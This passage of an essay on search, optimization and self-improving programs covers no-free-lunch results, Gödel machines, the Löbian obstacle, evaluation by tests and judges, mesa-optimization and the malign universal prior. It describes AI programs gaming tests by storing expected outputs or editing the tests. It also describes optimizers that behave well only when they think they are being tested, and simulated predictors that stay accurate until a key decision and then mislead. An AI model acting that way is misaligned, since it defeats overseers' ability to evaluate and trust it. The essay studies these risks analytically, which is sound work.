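If the uniform average is wrong, the universal prior is a natural replacement, since it gives more weight to problems that a short program can generate. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) worked out how much a search can gain from this prior. They weight each problem f in proportion to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f given the sets of options and possible values.

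They prove that there is a free lunch whenever the number of options is large enough. In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, one option has the value 1 and all the others have 0. If the needle is at the first option, a program of some small fixed length can describe the problem. If it is at a patternless position among a million, the program needs about 20 bits to specify the position. The two problems have the same values in a different arrangement but different weights, so Igel and Toussaint's condition fails. A search can take advantage of this by trying positions with short descriptions first.

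However, the average number of looks needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever the search. The needle problems are enough to cause this. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere among n options, every search takes (n + 1)/2 looks on average, because a 0 gives no clue to where the 1 is. Needle problems are also simple, since it takes only about log₂ n bits to give the position. The universal prior therefore always contains some fixed share c of evenly spread needle problems, however large n is, and the average is at least

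c · (n + 1)/2

If c were one in 1,000, the average would be at least 500 looks for a million options and at least 500,000 for a billion.

For computable searches, Everitt and colleagues also give a proof that resembles Legg's construction of a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. A program can simulate the search on every possible problem and output one on which the search finds the best option last. This problem is at most a constant more complex than the search, so its weight has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the number of options.

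The paper warns against overstating these results, because the constants may be tiny. For a search 100 bits long, the constant in the last proof is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so even with 2¹⁰⁰ options the proof would guarantee only that the search takes about one look. A few very hard problems can also make an average high. A search that takes one look on each of 999 problems and 500,000 on the thousandth averages about 501 looks.

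The result doesn't prevent a search process from finding an optimizer that is excellent on most simple problems, but it does show that simplicity helps less in search than in prediction. Solomonoff induction soon learns to predict a sequence that comes from a short program. But a short program can also define a function that is high at one point and flat everywhere else, which gives a search nothing to learn from until it hits that point. A search also has to choose between looking where it will learn most and where it expects the best value.

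Needle problems also show why Levin search doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, although Achille and Soatto noted that one might expect it to. For a needle among a million options, the shortest program that solves the problem may be one that prints the needle's position, which takes about 20 bits. The factor 2^L in Levin's guarantee is then about a million, so the guarantee is no better than checking every option. Levin search can do much better on a problem such as 3-SAT, where a program can read the whole formula and exploit its structure.

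### Self-play

*Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), also by Wolpert and Macready, proves that some searches are better than others at producing a champion through self-play, even on the uniform average. In self-play, players compete during training to produce a champion that then faces opponents. The 1997 theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only scores that depend on values the search has already seen, and a champion's score also depends on games it hasn't played yet.

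For example, suppose there are three candidates and two opponents, and the champion has to beat both opponents. Each of the six pairings has a fixed result, a win or a loss, so there are 64 possible tables of results. The search can play only two games before it names a champion.

One search always plays the first candidate against both opponents. If that candidate loses a game, the search selects the second candidate without testing it. The first candidate wins both games in 16 of the 64 tables, and the second would win both in 12 of the other 48, so this search succeeds in 28 tables.

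Another search drops the first candidate as soon as it loses and uses the second game to test the second candidate. If the second candidate also loses, the search names the third. This search succeeds in 32 tables. It does better because one defeat rules out a candidate, so another game with the first candidate would be wasted. This is true for every table of results, so the search relies only on the definition of a champion.

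The advantage here is only 32 tables to 28. Programs that train by self-play are so strong at chess for an unrelated reason. Chess has a great deal of structure, and a way of playing that beats one opponent usually helps against others. If chess results had as little pattern as those in most of the 64 tables, beating one opponent would be no evidence of how a program would do against another.

Wolpert had earlier objected to Dembski's use of the 1997 theorem because species don't all search one fixed fitness function. When one species changes, it alters what counts as fit for the others. This is a fair objection to applying the theorem directly to evolution, but the 2005 paper finds that the no-free-lunch result still holds in typical biological coevolution, where there is no champion. Coevolution alone therefore doesn't explain why evolution does better than blind search, and I think Felsenstein's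 point about smoothness is the stronger reply to Dembski.

### Where a better optimizer gets its fit

Wolpert and Macready express the fit between a search and its problems as a sum. For each possible problem, multiply the probability that the problem comes up by the probability that the search succeeds on it, then add the results. Suppose that nine times out of ten the three points from earlier form a smooth problem, with all the smooth problems equally likely and the other two equally likely. The search that tries the two ends then succeeds within two looks 80% of the time:

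0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.80

The search that tries the left end and then the middle succeeds 70% of the time:

0.9 × 4/6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.70

A search process that produces the better of these two has to favour it for some reason, possibly a bias in how the process starts. The route company's process makes altered copies of its best programs, which helps only if programs with similar code tend to do similarly well. Its programming language may also make it easy to write loops and comparisons, which are useful for planning routes. The company's programmers built in these advantages, whether or not they thought of them as information about routes.

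The other possible source is feedback, which Ashby's chess machine got from the results of its games. The route company's process gets feedback from the driving times on the 500 trips, which depend on the city's streets. Past problems help in the same way, to the extent that they contain information about new ones.

The bound p/q shows how much fit the process has to acquire, but it doesn't make acquiring that fit impractical. Suppose two searches in a million succeed half the time, and blind guesses succeed one time in a million. Testing searches at random would take about 500,000 candidates on average to reach a good one, and each candidate would need more than one run, because even a good search fails half the time. For a single problem, this saves little or nothing compared with a million blind guesses. As with the route planner, the gain comes from reuse. On 1,000 further problems, the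 same search would need about 2,000 runs, while blind guessing would need about a billion guesses.

This works only if the further problems resemble the ones used for testing. Wolpert and Macready show that without an assumption of this kind, a search's past record gives no reason to expect it to do well in future, even on the same problem. If, as the company assumes, tomorrow's trips are in the same city and mostly on the same streets, the 500 test trips are good evidence about the program the search found. They would be much weaker evidence in a city with a different street plan, and no evidence if the driving times there had been assigned to routes at random.

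## Whether a weaker process can recognise a stronger one

The route company can learn from its 500 test trips because measuring a driving time is much easier than planning a good route. Mahoney doubted that tests like this work beyond a limited range. In the same message in which he argued that a program cannot output a more complex one, he objected that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent reliably "would already be that smart". If he is right, a search process may find an optimizer stronger than itself but can't distinguish it from the failed candidates.

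The strength of the objection depends on how the tester evaluates the new program. It can check each answer the program gives, prove in advance that the program will do better, or run the program and measure the results.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

In a later message, Mahoney suggested testing agents on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. A laptop can check an answer in a few thousandths of a second by multiplying the two primes, but no known method can find them from their product on an ordinary computer. His other examples include finding a shorter program that prints a snapshot of Wikipedia, and proving theorems in a form that a machine can check.

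Mahoney thought even these tests fall short. Nobody has proved that any of the problems are hard, so solving one shows only that the solver is slightly ahead of everyone who has failed. Hard families of problems also have easy members. For example, finding numbers in a list that add up to zero is hard in general, but easy if the list contains both 1 and −1. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

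Factoring seems to be a counterexample to that conclusion. The tester picks two primes and multiplies them, so it knows the answer without factoring anything. If the old program can factor 200-digit numbers within an hour and the new one can factor 300-digit numbers in the same time, the new one is better at factoring within an hour, even if mathematicians later prove that factoring is easy. The tester can also move on to longer numbers when both programs succeed, whereas there is nothing more to measure between two chess programs that both play perfectly. The main weakness of the test is that it measures only skill at factoring.

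P versus NP is the question of whether some problems have answers that are quick to check but that no method always finds quickly. Such problems exist if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, Levin search would already be a quick way to find any answer that is quick to check, and Mahoney's objection would be roughly right for this kind of test. The question was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*.

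A proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP would leave a lot undecided in practice. "Quick" here means that the running time stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, and that power can be large. If checking an answer takes n steps and finding one takes n¹⁰, which is compatible with P = NP, then for n = 1,000 checking takes 1,000 steps and finding takes 10³⁰. A proof that P ≠ NP would be about the hardest cases, so it wouldn't guarantee that a tester can produce hard problems together with their answers. That would require functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying primes may be one, though nobody has proved it.

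Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a more precise estimate of the gap between finding and checking a solution for 3-SAT. If its constant c had been 0.1, solving a formula with 1,000 variables would have taken at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps in the worst case. The algorithms that refuted the hypothesis removed the basis for this estimate and for the lower bounds that theorists had derived from it for many other problems. But finding a solution with these algorithms can still take far more steps than checking one. Even a running time of 2^√n, far below the new bounds, would reach 2¹⁰⁰ steps at 10,000 variables and eventually exceed any fixed power of n.

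A problem can have some answers that are easy to check and others that are hard. A program can prove that a 3-SAT formula has a solution by showing one, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every formula without a solution. Likewise, the route company can check that a route takes 18 minutes but not that no quicker route exists. This usually doesn't matter for selection, because the company only needs to know that 18 minutes is better than 20.

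### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

A proof about a program could show how it will do on the next problem, which checking its answers one at a time doesn't show. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a proof searcher, an ordinary problem solver that may be quite poor, and a list of axioms. Some axioms describe the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory. Others give the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The last group defines the utility function, the quantity the machine should maximize, such as total expected reward over its remaining life. Computing time counts against utility, including the time spent looking for proofs.

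The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something the machine has observed in its own memory, so they can't write an invalid step. They can also propose a replacement for the machine's code. The searcher continues until it has a proof of this statement, for some time t₁ in the near future:

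utility of switching to the new code at t₁ > utility of continuing the search at t₁

The machine then checks that t₁ hasn't passed, waits until then, and transfers control to the new code, which may also overwrite the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem implies that a machine like this won't settle for a small improvement when waiting would bring a larger one, provided its axioms are consistent. This is because the right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the machine would find by waiting. Suppose its present code would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed, and a rewrite that ends all further searching would earn 110. If the machine would otherwise find a rewrite worth 150 an hour later, losing 5 units by waiting, then continuing is worth 145. The statement that it should switch now is therefore false, and the machine won't find a proof of it. However,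 consistent axioms could still allow such a proof if they describe the environment wrongly.

"Globally optimal" therefore means that switching is better than waiting for this particular proof searcher to find something else. The new code need not be the best program that exists, and the machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts that some environments and utility functions make a proof impossible. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. On an extreme reading, this would make only trivial improvements provable. Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events, so results about infinitely many cases are mostly irrelevant to it.

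Proofs are easiest to find when the claim is narrow. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a routine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install. The machine only has to prove that this change will bring more reward, not calculate how much. It is much harder to prove that a new route planner will save time next month, because that depends on traffic, which the axioms would have to describe reliably.

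The initial search for proofs is also slow. It divides its time as Levin search does, so a proof-writing program of l instructions, each chosen from K possible ones, gets a fraction K^(−l) of the time. With 64 possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets 2⁻¹²⁰. The search will take about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps before that program runs its first step, which is about 42 billion years at a billion billion steps a second. The machine could speed this up by improving its own searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the slow version.

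### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

The Gödel machine is a partial answer to Mahoney. Checking a proof only requires going through it line by line, so a simple checker can approve a program much more capable than itself. But a difficulty arises when the new program will also act, or rewrite itself, based on its own proofs.

Take an agent that does something only after proving from a set of axioms T that it is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The successor looks obviously safe. For any action b, the agent can prove

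if the successor does b, then T proves "b is safe"

To conclude that b really is safe, the agent also needs

if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents the agent from proving this in general. Under the theorem, T proves any statement φ for which it proves "if T proves φ, then φ". So if the agent could prove the second line for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

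The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add the assumption that φ is false, the extended system can prove that T doesn't prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's result, the extended system must therefore be inconsistent, which means T proves φ.

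Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying agents in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* illustrates it with a line of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Each agent goes through possible actions and utilities, from the highest utility down, and takes the first action it can prove will achieve the given utility. The agents ought to continue indefinitely. But suppose the next agent starts by looking for a proof that exploding has a high utility. If arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, but the present agent can't prove this. Every statement is provable in an inconsistent system, so proving that any statement is unprovable would prove the system consistent. The present agent therefore can't rule out that its successor will explode.

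In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions. They called this Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They accept something close to Mahoney's premise, that an agent able to predict in detail what a smarter successor will do would already be as smart. But they think the agent may still be able to trust its successor by reasoning about it in more general terms. *Vingean reflection*, an encyclopedia-style page, gives the example of Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through continuations, and so had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so effectively.

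Fallenstein and Soares's formal model divides an agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that it is good enough, and the verifier allows the action only if the proof is valid. An agent can then build a successor whose suggester it doesn't understand, as long as it understands the verifier. This would suit a weak process using a stronger one, but the Löbian obstacle stops the agent from trusting a verifier that uses the agent's own axioms.

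One way round the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms. T can't prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, but a stronger system can, for example T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms, each covering the system before it, can approve a successor with 99, which can approve one with 98. An ordinary chain like this runs out after 100 rewrites, and each successor can prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to be improvements.

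Giving an agent complete trust in its own future proofs causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. The agent reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will delay only if that version has proved the button will still get pressed, so it concludes that it can safely wait until tomorrow. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

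Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

A more promising approach doesn't require certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent might be 99.9% confident that whatever T proves is true, without having a proof of it. If a rewrite gains 1 unit when the axioms are sound and loses 100 when they aren't, its expected value is 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, so the agent should go ahead. The risk stays at 0.1% for the whole series of rewrites if the doubt is about axioms that every version shares. If each rewrite instead carried a separate 0.1% risk, the chance of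 getting through 1,000 of them without a failure would be 37%. Armstrong didn't prove that probabilistic agents would keep their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

The obstacle also matters less if the proof covers only one property of the new code. In Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, a program that modifies itself has to supply a proof with each change, which may be more practical now that language models and tools for verifying software have improved. A new route planner could come with a proof that it never sends a car the wrong way down a street marked one-way on the map. The company could rely on that guarantee without trusting the planner's own reasoning, but the proof wouldn't show that its routes are quicker.

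### How many games it takes

A tester doesn't need proofs if it can measure results. Like Ashby's chess machine, it can play two programs against each other and count the wins, but it needs enough games to rule out luck.

Suppose a new version wins a fraction p of its games against the old one, with no draws. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of games needed is then about

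n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True win rate of the new version | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

To detect a 55% win rate, the tester plays 783 games and keeps the new version if it wins at least 419. The number of games depends on the difference in strength between the two programs, not on how strong either is, so two beginners need as many games as two equally mismatched programs whose play no human can follow. The tester can therefore be far weaker than both players, which seems to be the best reply to Mahoney's objection.

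Testing requires more games as improvements get smaller. The few hundred games per change in the earlier example of Ashby's machine would reliably detect only an advantage of about eight percentage points or more. At one game a minute, 783 games take 13 hours, but confirming a 51% win rate takes two weeks.

Mahoney considered a contest in which a parent and its randomly modified child set each other problems whose answers are easy to check. He expected it to fail because the child would be less intelligent than the parent on average, and the test wouldn't be accurate enough to make up for this. To see how that can happen, suppose one new version in 1,000 wins 55% of its games against the old one and the rest win 49%. With the 419-win threshold, the good version passes about 80% of the time and each bad one passes 0.64% of the time. For every 1,000 candidates, the tester therefore accepts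 an average of 0.8 good versions and 6.4 bad ones. The good versions add 4 percentage points in total and the bad ones subtract 6.4, so the program gets worse.

A second match fixes this. Only about seven candidates in 1,000 have to play it, so it adds just 5,600 games to the original 783,000. After both matches, about 0.65 good versions and 0.04 bad ones are left, or 16 good for every bad one. Mahoney describes a real way for selection to fail, but playing more games can make the errors as rare as required.

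### When a high score means something else

Playing more games only reduces the effect of luck, so it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its operators measure improvement. Their example is an agent that edits its own code, runs a set of tests and keeps the version that passes more of them.

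A search that selects for passed tests keeps any version that passes more of them. A version might do so by writing better code, storing the expected outputs or changing the tests so that they always pass. The number of passed tests doesn't distinguish between these methods, and the last two may be much easier to find.

A more powerful search can be more likely to select a program that exploits flaws in the tests. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 contains a trick that gives it a perfect score, and candidates without the trick never score above 90%. A search that tries 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding the trick, so it almost always returns a program without it. A search that tries a million will find about 100 candidates with the trick, and all of them will outscore every candidate without it. The tester can keep some tests secret, but if it repeatedly uses them to select candidates,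 the search will start to select programs that exploit those tests as well.

It is hard to win the chess match without playing well, although a program can still win by exploiting a weakness peculiar to its opponent. Using several different opponents makes this less likely. Factoring is also hard to cheat at, because a program can't produce the right primes without in effect factoring the number, unless it finds out how the tester chose them. For many other tasks, no one has found a score this hard to cheat.

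### When people have to judge

Some results don't have a score. Mahoney noted that tests such as winning an election or making a hit film rely on the judgment of a large group, and asked how humanity could test for an intelligence greater than that of all people together. Research is a more immediate case, because a search process for improving AI may have to choose between projects long before anyone knows how they will turn out.

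In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices in AI safety research. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and the models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

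The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preference 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would do so 77% of the time. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could explain, the lowest at about 41%. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* on a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results show no sign that models get better at choosing the researcher's preference as they get better at other things.

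However, the test is small. By the formula for chess games, telling 60% from 50% takes 194 comparisons, about twice as many as the benchmark has, and Baig and colleagues give margins of roughly ten percentage points either way. Before discussion, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to pairs chosen for being clear. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and points out that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. No one knows whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

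Some of the models' errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

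Systematic errors are the main reason judgment is a weaker test than a chess match. If about 40 judges made independent errors and were each right 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Asking one model 40 times doesn't reach that accuracy, because it will mostly repeat the same mistakes. A search that selected proposals by the model's verdict would soon be full of proposals that echo the question.

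Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the models used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the experimental computing time, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance and scores the final result, so the model doesn't have to decide which problems are worth working on. TASTE tests something closer to that decision, and the model can't run an experiment to settle it.

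## Whether the found optimizer pursues what it was selected for

A test can accurately measure how capable a program is without showing what objective it pursues. The search scores only what a candidate does on the test cases. If the candidate is itself an optimizer, it also has an internal objective, which the search never scores directly.

Hubinger and colleagues use "base objective" for the criterion by which the search selects programs, and "mesa-objective" or "inner objective" for the criterion by which the found program chooses its own outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever the search happened to find that scored well on it. Once the search is over, the program's choices depend only on the mesa-objective.

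"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and scores 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in every training maze. If the agent later enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the door or to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, and it still navigates as skilfully as it did in training but pursues the wrong goal.

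The search may even favour a program with the wrong objective. Suppose a test for red takes 40 bits of code, a test for doors takes 60, and the programs are otherwise identical. A search that halves a program's weight for each extra bit favours the red-seeker by about a million to one. Another thousand mazes with red doors wouldn't change this, because both programs would reach the doors. One maze with a blue door would distinguish them, but the designers have to think of the difference in advance.

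More varied mazes help expose the red-seeker because it agrees with the base objective only by accident. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which an optimizer behaves well in order to be selected. Extra tests may not expose such an optimizer, since it would behave well in anything it took for a test.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

This problem may arise even in an idealized search. Solomonoff induction, which predicts using the universal prior, in effect searches all programs, favoring short ones. Unlike ordinary training, it never gets stuck before reaching a good program. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is nonetheless "malign", because much of the weight may go to programs containing intelligent beings with aims of their own.

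*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument. Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then locates the keyboard. The second may well be shorter, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the room is in now, and the prior doesn't depend on how long a program runs. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on what the person types.

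An indirect program, like the third one, can be the shortest way to write something. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter of code has to appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. A 1,000-letter program written directly would be 10,000 letters long. But Python's exec command runs any text as code, so the programmer can write that command the long way and put the ordinary program in quotation marks after it, using only about 1,044 characters.

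Very short programs can simulate whole worlds. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule, which can be written in 6 bytes in one programming language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and 2 more could specify which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

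The inhabitants of such a world might discover that its laws are simple. They could infer that short programs simulate their world and output bits read from it, and that these programs have appreciable weight in anyone's universal prior. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron. That program is long, so it has hardly any weight in the prior, but the inhabitants of a simple world could look for the shortest programs of this kind and control their output.

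The inhabitants might do this to gain influence in another universe. If someone there uses the prior to decide which program to run next, whoever controls the prediction could get them to run a program that serves the controller's own aims. But one wrong bit rules out a program that makes definite predictions, so the inhabitants would work out what the user is going to observe and print it correctly until an important decision came up, then print something else.

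One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and later switches must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the code doesn't have to include the switch. It contains only the laws of a world and its starting state, and the world's inhabitants form the plan to switch through their own reasoning as the program runs.

More data can't distinguish the two kinds of program as long as both predict correctly. If the program with the inhabitants is 3 bits longer than an honest one, it has one ninth of their combined weight whether there have been ten observations or ten trillion. If the argument is right, even a perfect record over an unlimited number of tests doesn't establish a program's objective.

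It doesn't contradict the guarantee that Solomonoff induction predicts accurately after enough observations, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates. The guarantee limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. If the honest program is 900 bits long, the total loss is at most about 900 bits. Giving the true next bit a probability of only 1% adds about 6.6 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows about 135 such errors, and one at the wrong moment could be enough.

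### The cost of locating the reader

The weight of these programs depends on their length. A program that models our world directly has to specify our laws of physics and the place where someone is collecting data. A program that simulates another world to make its predictions has to specify that world too, so it might seem certain to be longer.

Christiano answers that the inhabitants would ignore most of the places an honest program could point to and concentrate on those where someone bases an important decision on a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants' own world. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By these estimates, ignoring the rest lets the inhabitants give each remaining place between 10⁹ and 10¹² times as much weight, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

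That doesn't cover the 128 bits for describing their world, so the argument works only with a larger saving, most likely from location. Without a shortcut, picking one cubic metre and one second out of the history of the observable universe takes roughly 330 bits. If only a trillion of these combinations contain someone using the prior, picking one of them takes about 40. The inhabitants would then save 290 bits, well over the 128 required. But at the top of Xu's range, describing their world takes 8,000 bits, so saving 290 makes little difference.

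An honest program could also include an instruction to look only where someone is using the prior to decide something important, which might save these bits. But it would have to define "someone" and "decide" in code, whereas a program that simulates a simple world can produce beings who understand these concepts without defining them. Nobody has calculated how long either program would be.

The inhabitants might also be unable to control the simplest ways of reading their world, because a program that reads one cell from the first step onwards will have printed a vast number of bits before life evolves. Xu reports Christiano's reply that honest programs have the same problem, since they can't start reading at the first step either. Specifying a late starting time needn't make a program much longer, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

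A harder objection to answer is that nothing inside a world shows its inhabitants which part of it a program reads, or whether the program prints a given state as a 1 or a 0. They would have to guess, and if one guess in a million is right, they lose 20 bits by guessing. How much that matters again depends on how many bits an honest program needs to find its camera.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes having been sceptical for a different reason. If the best available prior implies that we are probably in a simulation, perhaps we should believe it, and then the prior isn't being attacked. Wyeth came to think that the prior is really mistaken. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from somewhere with a computer or an observer, so data from inside a star are as plausible in advance as data from a robot's camera. The simulation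 hypothesis therefore gains weight by explaining why the data come from a decision maker. On Wyeth's revised view, this is a mistake because anyone who uses the prior to make decisions already knows that the data come from one.

Wyeth quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who had replied to an earlier post. Suppose that the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state. The lengths to compare are then

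honest program: K(laws) + K(our start, given the laws) + K(pointer to our planet)

simulation: K(laws) + K(their start, given the laws) + K(pointer to one simulation)

Neither sum is obviously larger. Dai adds that the simulators could run a trillion simulations, each with about as much weight as the original, and together they would far outweigh it. Wyeth replies in the comments that picking out one simulation among a trillion can take an extra 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many.

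Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because so much has to go right for the simulators. Life has to evolve early enough in their world to keep the pointer to a simulation short, and they need plenty of spare computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they can never visit. Whenever they might have interfered but didn't, the programs that predicted interference lose their weight.

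### Agents that cannot compute the prior

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Beings inside a program could influence the universal prior, but they couldn't predict how anyone will use it, because it is not computable and they therefore can't calculate it or simulate its users. At most they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. But practical people would choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. So the beings couldn't influence the substitute, even though they could predict how people would use it.

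The setup is also circular, because the simulated user runs the program that contains the beings simulating the user. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, so the beings would have sent their message long before they saw the user read it.

A commenter replied that understanding a process doesn't require running a copy of it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government will trust without simulating the whole government. Chess programs also have to predict opponents who are predicting them, and they do well with cruder models of the later steps.

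According to nostalgebraist, this assumes that small approximation errors have small effects, which isn't true in some physical problems. For example, the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing takes up almost no space, but a calculation that ignores it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Another commenter warned that beings who could see a prediction of their own next message might send the opposite, and that the mathematical devices that prevent this contradiction might leave them able to send only random noise. The first commenter thought that some information could still get through, but nobody in the exchange had a formal model to settle the question.

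This difficulty matters for every search anyone can run, because all have limited computation. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a related gap between Solomonoff induction and its computable approximations. Because the approximations don't always converge, Neth argues that there is a tension between two replies from the method's defenders, namely that the choice of universal machine stops mattering with enough data and that people can use computable approximations. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why the attempt to find a computable universal predictor fails, and critically examines the idea that Solomonoff's method is a theoretical ideal for machine learning. Practical methods may therefore lack some of the ideal method's flaws and have others of their own.

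The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy takes the opposite view in a review below Xu's post. Kosoy thinks the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful system that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own observations rather than about the world as a whole, and can reason about which universes are likely to contain simulators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar risk for trained predictors under the name "anthropic capture". A predictor that gave a high probability to its training data coming from a simulation might forecast that the simulators were about to alter the world.

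These are reasons to take the possibility seriously in bounded searches, but they don't show that any such search would find a program of this kind. Kosoy describes the idea informally and leaves the formal analysis for later.

### Charging programs for their running time

Simulated worlds get high weight under the universal prior because it does not penalize running time. The speed prior does, by adding the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, the same sum Levin search uses to order programs. The invented figures below show how this penalty can reverse the result.

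| Program | Length in bits | log₂ of running time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct predictor that uses shortcuts | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| World whose inhabitants make the predictions | 300 | 200 | 500 |

If programs are weighted by length alone, the simulated world has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the direct predictor, but if running time is also penalized, the direct predictor has 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the simulated world. The inhabitants have to evolve, learn the laws of their world and simulate other universes before they can predict anything, and all of those steps add to the program's running time.

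The same penalty applies to an honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning, so the programs that remain mostly use shortcuts. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant favoured limiting the length and running time of the programs, and argued that the usual bound on total error still holds. Another replied that the search might then find an efficient predictor with goals of its own. Such a predictor would be right nearly all the time, well within the bound, and could choose when to be wrong. It could also make false predictions about actions that the user then decides against, and no observation would ever correct them. The second participant offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds could rule out such predictors.

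### Whether the smallest circuit is safe

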